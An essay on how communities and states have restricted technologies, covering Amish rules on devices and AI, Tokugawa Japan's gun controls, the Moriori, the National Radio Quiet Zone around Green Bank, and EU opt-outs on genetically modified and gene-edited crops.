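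Many Amish men now work in construction, factories or small firms. Community leaders worried about the effect on families and churches, but Marcus Yoder, who directs an Amish and Mennonite heritage center in Holmes County, told WOSU (2024) that small businesses had helped people stay close. MIT Technology Review reports that Amish shops tend to have ten or fewer employees, and that bishops often make owners sell larger ones.

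The evidence is mixed on whether non-farm jobs lead people to leave the church. Greksa (2002) found that most men in the Geauga settlement in Ohio had become wage laborers without any rise in the share of children leaving. In Lancaster County, the move away from farming had coincided with more departures.

The change has made the Amish more vulnerable to outside competition, because a furniture maker has to sell to outsiders at prices they will pay and through whatever ordering system they use. Ems met one whose customers had switched to ordering online. The furniture maker found a service that turned their emails into faxes and his replies into emails, which was slow but kept the internet out of his office.

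### Smartphones, the internet and AI

Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned cell phones although their churches forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. In her view, this is not simple hypocrisy, because families and churches work out acceptable uses through continual conversation and revise the church's rules, the Ordnung, later or not at all. "Plain computers" made for Amish offices can handle documents and spreadsheets but have no internet connection, sound or games.

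Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* contrasts her view with that of another writer, Jantzi, who expected Facebook and its imitators to eventually undermine central Amish values. It is too early to know who is right, because children born in 2007, when phones began to bring fast internet access, are only now reaching the age when they choose whether to join the church.

Some Amish businesses already use AI. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a repost from New York Magazine, describes journalist Erik German's visit to the Wengerd family in Holmes County. Their church forbids smartphones and social media but permits flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. One family member owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees. According to Dupré in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, he said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine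 and voicemail.

Such users are probably rare. Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those with access have tried generative AI. In a settlement of 38,775 people, that means fewer than about 1,900 have tried it.

The Wengerds' experience shows two weaknesses in rules about devices. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that Lewis Wengerd, who is 21, needed to research an excavating machine when he had no computer nearby, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. His church had banned smartphones, but he could reach the service through a phone it allowed, and checking him for banned devices would not have revealed this.

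The other weakness is the line between work and home. The family uses AI mostly at work, and John Wengerd, 19, said he was glad he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. But his relative Daniel, a minister, had a chatbot help write a valentine to his wife, so AI could play a part in the marriage without a computer in the living room. Daniel's wife guessed its source because it didn't sound like him, and the family laughed about it. She might not have noticed if the chatbot had imitated him better.

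### The dependence objection

Kelly admires the Amish but objects to treating them as a model. "Even the Amish depend on others to invent these other possibilities," he said, according to eWeek. He wants people to be selective about the technology in their own lives while society keeps inventing more. He argues that people have an obligation to increase technology for the sake of others, because Beethoven needed somebody to have invented the piano and a future genius may need an instrument that does not exist yet.

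Amish communities depend heavily on outside technology. Amish workshops buy diesel fuel from outside, and their workers ride in other people's vans. Many Amish farmers plant genetically modified corn that resists a stalk-eating insect, because broken stalks would mean a lot of heavy lifting with their old equipment. Kelly also met a strict Mennonite family who made parts for air-powered motors on a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine, which the owner's 14-year-old daughter operated.

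The best defense of Amish reliance on outsiders is that the Amish never set out to be self-sufficient. Nolt writes that their goal is a particular kind of community, not technological "purity." Hiring a driver fits that goal, because the rule against owning cars was meant to stop people from becoming too independent. The Amish also pay for what they use by selling furniture, food and construction work. A way of life can be legitimate even if not everyone could adopt it, just as nobody would call a town of schoolteachers a fraud because the world could not survive on teaching alone.

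This is a good defense of the Amish as a minority, but it does not make them a model for a whole country. If everyone refused to own a car, there would be no drivers to hire. The Amish also benefit from other people's mistakes. Kelly's impression is that they adopt a technology about 50 years after everyone else, when its harms and benefits are clear and it has become cheap. A society with no earlier adopters to learn from would have to discover the harms for itself.

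### Using the method for AI

Several writers want to apply the Amish approach to AI. Some call it "Amistics", a word for a culture's choices about which technologies to live with. New Philosopher credits the novelist Neal Stephenson with coining the word in *Seveneves*. Risse (2023), in *Learning from the Amish*, argues that in the age of AI, technology should be about as central to ordinary politics as it is to the Amish. One difficulty, according to *Why We Need Amistics for AI* in The New Atlantis, is that when people say "we" should decide about AI, they are often fighting over who belongs to "we".

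The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman applied the idea to his own profession in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024). He had tried NotebookLM, a Google system that answers questions from documents the user supplies, by giving it his laboratory's long paper on the size of YouTube and some press articles. It produced a good summary with careful footnotes. When he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that his documents were not about biology.

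Those limits made him trust it more than ChatGPT, and that trust worried him. Such a summary would have earned a graduate student a reasonably high grade. But part of a scholar's job is to teach students to read and connect ideas for themselves, and he feared that he and his students might lose that ability. He asked whether scholars could hold an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they wanted from these tools and whether the changes were worth what might be lost.

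His example also suggests that removing functions from a device, as the Amish do, doesn't always make it safer. A black-box phone is less tempting than a smartphone because it does less. NotebookLM also did less than a general chatbot, but it was more reliable at the task he was afraid of giving up. A group that wanted to protect a skill would have to restrict the tools that replace it, even those with few functions.

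A university department could borrow much of the procedure without sharing a religion. Suppose its members agree that first-year students will write their literature reviews without AI, while older researchers may use it to search for papers. Two volunteers promise to give up a new tool if the department decides against it, then try it for a semester. Everyone then discusses what happened to the students' work before voting on the tool. The department might allow the tool only on a shared computer in the library, for much the same reason that the Amish put telephones at the ends of lanes.

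Enforcement would be harder than among the Amish, because a student could use a chatbot at home without any visible sign, such as a wire running to the house. The department could fail a student it caught, but most of its members have friends, housing and health care that do not depend on their colleagues' approval. Few people would want a university to have as much power over its members as an Amish church has. The department could also lose grants to researchers elsewhere who used AI to publish twice as much.

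Kelly doubted that outsiders could copy the method, because they are good at trying things but bad at giving them up as a group. He had seen no evidence of people giving things up with one another's support. Ems also warns against copying the Amish model in full, though she recommends making decisions about AI collectively. The method would probably work best in small groups whose members already meet often and agree on what they want to protect, such as a school where parents and teachers care more about children's writing than about how quickly they finish it. If members disagree about what to protect, a vote may not settle much. The Wenger Mennonites could leave and start another church, but parents who lose a vote about AI may have only one school within reach.

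## Japan's retreat from firearms and the conquest of the Moriori

An Amish settlement needs no army, because the United States defends the land around it. A country that refuses a weapon may have no such protector, and its neighbors can use the weapon against it. Japan faced this danger when it restricted guns for more than two centuries, but it remained independent afterward. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had renounced killing. They were invaded in 1835, and less than 30 years later only about a hundred of them were alive.

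### Guns in a divided country

For more than a century before 1600, regional lords called daimyo fought one another for control of Japan. Morillo's *Guns and Government* (1995) treats their domains as separate states competing to survive, and the number of domains fell steadily as the wars went on.

In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the island of Tanegashima. According to Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder, and told a swordsmith to copy them. Within two years several workshops were making copies. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, gun units made up about 30% of its forces. In 1600, the year of the battle that decided the civil wars, the lord of Sendai fielded 1,200 gunners in an army of 2,670.

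A lord who ignored guns in those years would probably have lost his domain to one who used them. But Morillo argues that guns were not the main cause of the change in Japanese warfare. Lords had begun building stronger governments before 1543, and guns are of limited use in battle without a government that can gather, pay and drill the men who fire them. The wars eventually produced a government strong enough to control guns.

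### How the Tokugawa controlled them

The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted weapons mainly to stop its lords from rebelling. Many of them were former enemies.

An earlier ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had ordered villagers in 1588 to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. His officials mostly collected blades. A record from one province lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

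The shogunate put more effort into controlling the makers. In 1607 it ordered gun and powder manufacturers to move to the town of Nagahama and to get permission for every order. It paid the gunsmiths even when they made nothing, so they had less reason to sell in secret. The blogger lupusyonderboy reports in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* that by 1673 the government was ordering 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate, arming the 10,000 gunners who supposedly fought at the battle of Nagashino in 1575 would have taken about 52 years.

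Other rules kept the lords poor and easy to watch. They had to spend every other year in the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and travel there with expensive retinues, while their wives and heirs lived in the city as hostages. Guards on the main roads checked for guns being brought into Edo and for hostages trying to leave. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki, which made it hard for lords to buy weapons abroad.

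The controls did not stop all secret gunmaking. MLIT reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade, then set up a hidden works that ran until the nineteenth century. The system could withstand this because guns do not copy themselves and one domain's secret stock was not enough to win a war.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book argues that the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years after 1637. The review called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock." Perrin attributed much of it to the samurai, the warrior class, who admired swords and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill his social superior. He also quoted an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855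 and thought the islanders hardly knew how to use a gun.

Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, including surveys of the guns villagers owned.

| Place | Year | Villagers' guns |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto (major parts of the domain) | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Kumamoto (major parts of the domain) | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
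| Shiiba mountain (955 households) | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

In Matsumoto the peasants were better armed than the samurai, who had only 200 guns. Japan may have had 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period. Farmers fired them at the boars and deer that ate their crops. Samurai kept theirs for hunts, processions and target practice, and the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes the gun as "domesticated" because its role came to depend on who owned it.

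The Japanese did largely stop shooting at each other. In the Shimabara-Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, villagers and government troops both used guns, and most of the estimated 37,000 rebels and family members died. One lord confiscated 324 guns from the survivors. His successor returned them in 1639, which suggests that Japan was not abandoning guns. He apparently trusted the villagers not to use them on him, and in later protests villagers fired guns as signals but hardly ever at people. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other.

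Villages did much of the enforcement. When one man asked to keep his gun for another year, his village judged him selfish and gave the gun to somebody it trusted more. Amish districts similarly allow a machine for one purpose and forbid it for another, but Japan's penalties were much harsher. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Unlike Amish adults, who choose baptism, the villagers were never asked whether they agreed to the shogunate's rules.

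Historians also disagree about why gunmaking declined. lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge, who thinks peace made guns irrelevant, and Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking. Production at Sakai, another gunmaking center, gives Astroth some support. Its gunsmiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s but 3,883 in 1653, long after the civil wars had ended, because farmers wanted them. By about 1700 they were making 500 a year or fewer. The sharpest drops came when officials tightened the rules on village guns, and people who couldn't get a licensed gun bought unregistered ones. Peace can explain why lords needed fewer guns, but it doesn't explain why farmers had to buy them illegally.

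The controls also stopped most improvement in guns, so Japan froze the technology more than it gave it up. In 1721 a Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock, a newer type of gun that needs no burning cord, but Japan went on using matchlocks.

Perrin also drew the broader lesson that a no-growth economy "is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life." The historian Richard Watt, reviewing the book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, could not see how the story proved this (Watt 1979, *A Giant Step Back*). Watt was right, because limiting one kind of weapon is very different from ending economic growth.

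### Why the policy lasted, and how it ended

The policy lasted partly because one government ruled every lord in Japan. A lord who obeyed could expect the shogunate to restrain his neighbors too, so disarming did not leave him vulnerable to them. Peace at home made the rules easier to accept, and they helped preserve it by making war harder to start. The sea kept most foreigners out. After its invasions of Korea failed in the 1590s, Japan fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century, and no strong country nearby tried to conquer it.

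lupusyonderboy calls Japan as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets, and compares the disarming of its lords to the disarming of all the world's powers. The comparison works from the inside. Seen from Europe, though, Japan was only one place where guns had stopped improving, while European armies kept developing theirs.

In 1853 American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The sea no longer protected the country, and the shogunate had neither the money nor the gunsmiths to rearm quickly. It had to let the lords build up their own forces, which it had spent two centuries trying to prevent, and some of those lords helped overthrow it in 1868. In *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, Howell (2024) describes the war that overthrew the shogunate as part of Japan's first large-scale conflict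 in two centuries. He argues that military reforms and new technology contributed to the fighting along with the political upheaval.

Thousands of old matchlocks were still in storehouses. The new government fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against samurai rebels, and some were still in service against Russia in 1904. Having kept guns, people who could shoot, and a functioning state helped Japan rearm. Japan was also fortunate that the Americans had come for trade and not for land. Even so, the regime that had enforced the restrictions fell only 15 years after the American ships appeared.

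### The Moriori

The Moriori had lived alone on the Chatham Islands for centuries, in nine tribes with a peak population of about 2,000. After a bloody conflict between some of the tribes, an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua banned killing and cannibalism forever, and reinforced the ban with a curse: "May your bowels rot the day you disobey". The islanders called this rule Nunuku's Law and, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, lived peacefully under it for 600 years.

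A British ship reached the islands in 1791. Sealers followed and destroyed the seal colony, which had been the Moriori's main source of food and clothing. Some Europeans and Māori settled among them without much trouble.

Meanwhile, on the New Zealand mainland, Māori tribes had obtained European guns and were fighting what historians call the Musket Wars. Wikipedia's *Moriori genocide* treats the conquest of the Moriori as part of those wars. In November 1835, members of two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chathams on a European ship, the *Rodney*, in search of land and resources. The first voyage took three days. The ship then went back for about 430 more people, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*.

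The Moriori still outnumbered the newcomers by almost two to one. They held a council at Te Awapātiki, where the elders argued that Nunuku's Law was a sacred covenant with their gods, and the council decided not to kill. The Moriori killed no Māori, even as the invaders walked across the islands claiming the land, killed between a sixth and a fifth of the Moriori, and enslaved the rest.

The Moriori population fell by 94%, from about 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, when a magistrate ordered the release of those still enslaved. The invaders killed around 300 people at the start, so about four-fifths of the deaths came later. Captors killed some of the slaves, and many others died of European diseases or, as Te Ara reports, of *kongenge*, or despair. The diseases might have killed many Moriori even without an invasion, and influenza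 and measles epidemics in 1838 and 1840 also killed Māori on the islands.

The Moriori survive, although many people believed they had died out with Tommy Solomon in 1933. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that Moriori descendants signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in February 2020, which resolved their historical claims and took legal effect two years later.

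### The argument from military competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has given the name "military–economic adaptationism" to a theory of why societies end up with the technologies they have. In his account, military and economic competition limit which ways of using technology can last. The military half of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies give a large advantage in war.
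2. A society without them is weaker than a rival that has them.
3. Sooner or later a rival uses that advantage, and the weaker society either adopts the technology or loses its independence.
4. After enough time, therefore, nearly all the societies that remain are ones that adopted it.

Every ruler might prefer a world without guns and still buy them for fear of neighboring rulers.

Sixteenth-century Japan fits the argument well, but the next two centuries do not, unless the third step can take a very long time. That step depends on a rival that can attack and wants to, and Japan had none. The shogunate had suppressed its rivals at home, and no foreign power with better guns came in force until 1853. Japan then rearmed within a generation, as the argument predicts.

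A delay of that length makes the argument less useful for predicting what will happen to any particular society. Suppose a society that refuses guns has a 1 in 500 chance each year of meeting a conqueror who has them. It has about a 65% chance of lasting 214 years, the time between the expulsion of the Portuguese and Perry's arrival, and a 30% chance of lasting 600. Several generations could live under the restriction without being conquered. But the yearly risk can also rise suddenly, as it did for both peoples when foreign ships began to reach them, and the safe years beforehand are little indication that it will.

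Dafoe thinks that theories stressing social choice and theories stressing technological pressure can each be right at a different scale of analysis. Politics can decide what happens to guns in one country over a few generations, but across the whole world and many centuries, it is hard to find an independent state that did without them.

The conquest of the Moriori is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems. The Moriori had never decided to keep guns out, so their islands were not a low-tech zone in the usual sense. They had renounced killing. If they had owned a musket for every adult and still obeyed Nunuku's Law, the invaders would still have won. If they had been willing to fight with clubs, their numbers might have saved them, or the invaders' guns and experience of war might have been too much. The case shows the danger of renouncing force when no one else will provide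 protection much more clearly than it shows the danger of lacking a particular weapon.

McKibben was writing mainly about genetic engineering when he offered Japan as a hopeful precedent, though he also thought research on human-level AI should stop. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to Japan's part in the Second World War, but left out the two centuries in which the policy had helped keep the peace. A better reply to McKibben is that Japan kept its firearms and regulated their manufacture and use, under conditions that other countries rarely have.

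Those conditions would be hard to reproduce for AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that artificial general intelligence could give the first country to build it an immense military and economic advantage, so limits on research might encourage other countries to go faster. The shogunate avoided this problem among its lords because it had power over all of them. A single country that restricted AI would have no such power over its rivals and could not count on two centuries before they caused it trouble. Japan is a more encouraging example for an agreement that covers every rival, provided that someone can inspect the places where AI is developed.

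## Radio silence in West Virginia and crops without genetic modification in Europe

Tokugawa officials could count only the guns that villagers registered. Inspectors have an easier job in two modern zones, because instruments can detect what crosses the boundary. The National Radio Quiet Zone, in the mountains of Virginia and West Virginia, limits radio transmitters to protect a telescope and a government listening station. Most European Union countries forbid farmers to grow genetically modified crops. A stray signal appears in the telescope's data, and a laboratory can find a foreign gene in a truckload of corn. Even so, Wi-Fi is now common near the telescope, and European farmers feed genetically modified soybeans to their cows.

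### A valley for a telescope

Radio telescopes pick up radio waves from stars, gas and galaxies, which are so faint that a household appliance can drown them out. In the 1950s, the astronomers planning a national observatory wanted a site at least 50 miles from any city, with mountains to shield it from cities farther away, according to a presentation by the National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO). They chose Green Bank, West Virginia.

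The West Virginia Legislature protected the site first, in 1956, with the *Radio Astronomy Zoning Act*. Two years later federal officials added a much larger zone of about 13,000 square miles, slightly larger than Maryland. It also protects Sugar Grove, then a Navy receiving station and now a National Security Agency (NSA) site. Both sets of rules were in place before the observatory built its telescopes, so the astronomers had little need to take anything away from the people who lived there. The state law (*West Virginia Code §37A-1-4*) even exempts electrical equipment that was there before the observatory, along with any replacements.

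NRAO's *National Radio Quiet Zone* explains that the federal rule covers only new or modified transmitters that are permanent, fixed and licensed, such as phone masts and radio stations. A company that wants to build one sends the observatory the transmitter's location, height, frequency and power, and engineers calculate how much of the signal will get past the mountains. If too much will, they may suggest lowering the power, moving the mast behind a ridge or aiming the antenna away from Green Bank. If the two sides can't agree, the observatory can object to the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision.

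The federal rule restricts cell phone masts, not the phones themselves, although WVTF's *Study recommends changes that could improve communication gap* (2026) describes the zone as an area where cell phones aren't allowed. The rule is barely noticeable in most of the zone, and the Green Bank Observatory says many people live there without realizing it.

Near the telescope, the state law is much stricter. Within two miles, nobody may run electrical equipment that interferes with the telescope. Out to ten miles, the law also limits the strength of radio waves from any electrical equipment. *West Virginia Code §37A-1-3* sets the limit at 10 microvolts per meter, measured ten feet away, for equipment less than three miles from the telescope. Just inside the ten-mile line, the limit is 9 microvolts per meter measured 50 feet away, which is looser because radio waves weaken as they spread.

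Hardly any modern transmitter could meet these limits. A home router that sends out a tenth of a watt evenly in all directions produces about 570,000 microvolts per meter at ten feet, or 57,000 times the strictest limit. The law exempts equipment built or shielded so that it doesn't interfere, so a router is not automatically illegal. Astronomers measure the brightness of radio sources in janskys, and many of the objects they study are fainter than one jansky. From ten miles away, with no hills in between, the router would measure about 150 million janskys. The dish rejects most signals that arrive from the side, and the mountains block many others, but together they would have to weaken the router's signal about 150 million times to bring it down to one jansky.

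The penalties are light for such strict limits. *West Virginia Code §37A-1-5* sets a fine of $50, plus $50 for each day the owner knowingly keeps using the equipment after written notice from the county prosecutor. Someone who ignored the notice for 30 days would owe $1,550.

### How a patrol finds a source

Observatory technicians look for interference from a truck that carries receivers and directional antennas. The frequency of a signal suggests what sort of device is producing it. They turn an antenna until the signal is strongest, draw a line on a map in that direction, then drive somewhere else and do it again. The source should be near where the lines cross. An error of five degrees puts them about 900 feet off at two miles, so they take more bearings as they get closer, until they reach a particular house or barn.

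West Virginia Explorer's *National Radio Quiet Zone* describes visits to the owners of interfering equipment. The owners may not know anything is wrong, because a damaged electric fence or a faulty heating pad can give off radio noise without being a transmitter. Most people are happy to have a broken fence fixed, and a friendly visit works better than a $50 fine.

The observatory has more control over its own land. Its staff drive diesel vehicles near the telescope because the spark plugs in gasoline engines give off radio waves.

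### Routers, ambulances and satellites

The patrols worked well when strong sources were rare and their owners had little reason to keep them running. Wi-Fi changed both conditions, because routers are cheap and families use them every evening. In his 2021 book *The Quiet Zone*, the journalist Stephen Kurczy reported that Wi-Fi was common in Green Bank homes. The federal rule doesn't cover routers because they are unlicensed. The state law can cover those within ten miles, and most are easy to detect because they broadcast their own names. But technicians who once looked for a single faulty fence would now have to visit much of the valley.

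Astronomers can work around Wi-Fi interference by discarding the frequencies it uses and observing at others, but they lose whatever they might have seen at the discarded frequencies.

Emergency crews have a stronger claim to an exception than people who want to watch films. Rick Gillespie, the emergency services coordinator for Pendleton County, told WVTF that people without a cell signal can't report a heart attack or a house fire, and that responders often can't reach one another. *Federal Data Shows Emergency Communication Woes For 2 W.Va. Counties* (Young, 2026) also reports that the radio limits have made it very hard for crews to communicate in a crisis. In 2024, nine West Virginia counties and one in Virginia passed resolutions asking for help.

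The NSA and the National Science Foundation, which funds the observatory, then hired consultants for a two-year study, released in August 2026. According to WVTF, the study recommends possibly changing how the zone is mapped, which could lift restrictions in some areas. Gillespie said the agencies had agreed to help the counties find tower sites that would fill dead zones without disturbing the receivers. They had also shown some willingness to help pay for the towers, which the counties could hardly afford themselves. The zone would remain in place under these changes. The local governments took about 66 years to make a joint request and waited two more for a study, and people still can't call an ambulance from some roads.

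Satellites are harder to manage than towers because mountains don't block signals from overhead and rules for fixed ground transmitters don't apply to them. For years SpaceX did not offer its Starlink internet service in much of the zone. By 2025 it was offering home service to nearly everyone there except people closest to the protected sites. *Toward Spectrum Coexistence* (Nhan et al., 2024) describes trials by SpaceX and the observatory in which Starlink satellites redirected or switched off their beams when they passed close to where the Green Bank telescope was pointing. The method reduced interference, but it depends on SpaceX's cooperation, and other companies are launching satellites too.

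Some people have moved to Green Bank because they believe radio waves make them ill. In blind experiments, people with this condition generally can't tell whether a transmitter is on, although their symptoms can be severe. They use the zone much as Toffler hoped people would use his slow communities, but nobody designed it for them. If satellites and towers can serve the whole valley without disturbing the telescope, the observatory will have no reason to object, and these residents will lose the radio silence they moved there for.

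### Letting countries refuse an approved crop

The EU decides centrally which genetically modified crops are safe to grow. Once it had approved a crop, national governments had little power to ban it, a case of pre-emption. The governments disagreed so deeply that the system barely worked. Under the rules adopted in 2003, they never reached the required majority for or against an approval, according to a European Commission paper reproduced by EU Monitor. By 2015 farmers could legally grow only one modified crop, a corn called MON 810. The American company Monsanto had given it a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks.

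The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) returned some of the decision to national governments. While the EU is considering a company's application to grow a genetically modified crop, a government can demand, without giving a reason, that the company exclude all or part of the country. The company has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the exclusion takes effect.

If the company objects, or if the EU has already approved the crop, the government can still pass its own ban. It must give grounds such as agricultural policy, land use, town planning, social and economic effects, or the need to keep modified material out of other products. It can't ban the crop as unsafe, because EU scientists have already assessed its safety. It also has to send the Commission a draft of the ban and wait 75 days before adopting it.

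MON 810 was already approved, so the law gave governments from April to October 2015 to demand exclusion without giving reasons. Nineteen did so, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Monsanto contested none of the demands, so no government had to justify its demand. NFU's *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs* lists France, Germany, Italy and Poland among the nineteen. Belgium excluded only Wallonia, and Britain, then still an EU member, excluded only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Germany made an exception for research.

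The opt-outs made no immediate difference to what farmers grew, because none of the five countries that grew modified corn had asked for one, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). An Irish government spokesman told reporters that Ireland saw no need to ban a crop nobody was going to grow there. In the Czech Republic, which did not opt out, farmers began planting the corn on small areas in 2005 and then gradually stopped, which iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes to the paperwork. Farmers had little to gain from the corn where corn borers were not a serious pest, so a ban did them little harm.

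### How far pollen travels

Wind carries corn pollen, so a country that bans genetically modified corn can still receive its pollen from a neighbor. Since April 2017, countries that grow modified crops have had to take precautions near their borders with countries that ban them, unless geography makes this unnecessary. Farmers within the countries that grow these crops also need precautions, usually keeping a distance between modified and unmodified fields.

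How much distance modified and unmodified crops need between them depends on how much mixing the law allows. EU law requires a label on food or feed if approved modified material makes up more than 0.9% of any ingredient. Below that level, a producer can omit the label if the traces are accidental or technically unavoidable. The threshold is a political compromise about labeling, not a safety limit, since it applies only to crops the EU already considers safe to eat.

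Henry and colleagues (2003) measured how far pollen spread from modified forage corn in the British government's farm trials. The first two columns of the table give their estimates of the distance needed to reduce cross-pollination to a given level. The last column gives the area of the strip that would have to surround a square field of four hectares (about ten acres) to provide that distance.

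| Cross-pollination | Distance needed | Surrounding strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 24.4 meters | 2.1 hectares |
| 0.3% | 80 meters | 8.4 hectares |
| 0.1% | 257.7 meters | 41.5 hectares |

Each reduction of cross-pollination to a third takes slightly more than three times the distance. A radio signal in open air would fall to about a ninth over the same increase in distance, so distance is a much better barrier to radio than to pollen. The land requirement grows faster than the distance. At 0.9% the strip is about half the size of the field, but at 0.1% it is ten times the size of the field. If the same pattern continued, which the trials can't establish, reaching 0.01% would take roughly three kilometers. A rule that tolerated no pollen would in practice ban the crop from any district where a neighbor grew ordinary corn.

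The farmer can still plant crops other than corn in the strip. The neighbor's harvest may also contain less modified material than these figures suggest, because grain from the exposed edge gets mixed with grain from deeper in the field. But pollen isn't the only source of modified material, since seed bags may contain a few modified seeds and a combine harvester can carry grain from one farm to the next.

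Governments drew very different conclusions from such evidence. Sanvido and colleagues (2008), in *Definition and feasibility of isolation distances for transgenic maize cultivation*, found that European countries had proposed isolation distances from 25 to 800 meters. Their own review of the experiments supported 50 meters for grain corn and 20 meters for corn that farmers chop whole for fodder. Germany required 150 meters from ordinary corn and 300 meters from organic corn. The extra distance reflects what organic farmers stand to lose, since pollen is no more likely to fertilize an organic plant.

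### Who pays when crops mix

If a neighbor's grain goes over the threshold, the neighbor may have to sell it for less. German law makes the grower of the modified crop pay for the loss even if that grower followed every rule. If several growers could have been the source, the neighbor can claim the whole amount from any one of them. Germany's constitutional court upheld these rules in 2010. Denmark instead charged growers a fee per hectare that went into a compensation fund. Spain, which grows most of Europe's modified corn, has no special liability law, so neighbors there have to rely on the ordinary courts.

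These differences determine who bears the burden of keeping the crops apart. A German farmer considering planting MON 810 has to weigh a possible lawsuit against the damage that caterpillars might do, and could reasonably decide against it even without a ban. An organic farmer in Spain may have to pay for tests and plant late so that the crop doesn't flower at the same time as genetically modified maize nearby.

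The effect of the EU's 0.9% labelling threshold also depends on what the modified material is measured against, as a dispute over honey showed. The Bavarian beekeeper Karl Heinz Bablok found traces of pollen from MON 810, a modified corn grown on a nearby government research plot, in his honey. In 2011 the EU's highest court treated pollen as an ingredient of honey and ruled that such honey needed approval as a modified food. Modified pollen could easily make up more than 0.9% of the pollen in a jar. In 2014 the EU reclassified pollen as a natural part of honey, so inspectors would measure modified pollen against the whole jar instead. All pollen together makes up well under 1% of honey, so honey from bees that visited the same fields would no longer need a label.

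### Modified feed from abroad

The 2015 law covers only growing, so governments that use it must still allow modified products to be imported and traded. European farms depend on roughly 30 million tonnes of imported soybeans and soybean meal a year, much of it from countries where nearly all soybeans are modified. A French farmer who may not plant modified corn can therefore feed modified soy to cows. The feed carries a label, but EU law doesn't require one on milk or other products from animals that ate it.

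In 2015 the Commission proposed letting governments ban modified food and feed as well. According to a European Parliament summary, these uses account for many more approvals than growing modified crops does. The Parliament rejected the proposal that October, by 577 votes to 75. Many members thought it was unworkable in a single market without border checks, and farmers warned that replacing the imported soy would be very expensive.

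Bans on growing genetically modified crops satisfy people who are concerned about the local landscape or the purity of seed on neighboring farms. They do much less for people who object to genetic modification itself, because their countries still buy modified crops from farmers in Brazil and Argentina.

### Edited plants and the return of pre-emption

Laboratories can detect MON 810 because they know which foreign gene to look for. Gene editing, a newer set of techniques, can instead make a small change to a plant's own DNA. If the same change could also occur through natural mutation, no test can tell whether a breeder made it, as the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges.

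In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the same law as other modified organisms, so countries could ban them too. The new regulation changes that. The European Parliament approved it on June 17, 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. According to the European Commission, it came into force on July 16, but the old rules continue until it starts to apply on July 17, 2028.

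The regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with changes that could also have come from nature or conventional breeding. For a plant to qualify, an editor may delete any amount of its DNA, but may replace or insert no more than 20 chemical letters at one spot. Longer insertions must come from plants that breeders could have crossed with it. The plant can have no more than 20 changes per copy of its genome. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide can't qualify, however small the change. Edited plants that don't qualify for category 1 belong to category 2.

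Governments will still be able to ban the growing of category 2 plants and older modified crops such as MON 810. They will lose that power over category 1 plants, because the EU's rules on modified organisms, including the opt-out, won't apply to them. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* mentions low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant corn among the edited crops that companies outside the EU are selling or developing. If a low-gluten wheat met the category 1 limits, a Hungarian farmer could plant it in 2028 even if the government objected.

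Farmers will still be able to avoid category 1 plants, because bags of seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and a public database will list the plants. Food made from them needs no such label. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, but unavoidable traces will not put them in breach of organic rules. Governments may also take steps to protect organic farms, especially on islands. The regulation sets no percentage limit for traces. A limit would be hard to enforce because a laboratory may be unable to identify them, so the system relies on records that begin with the seed bag.

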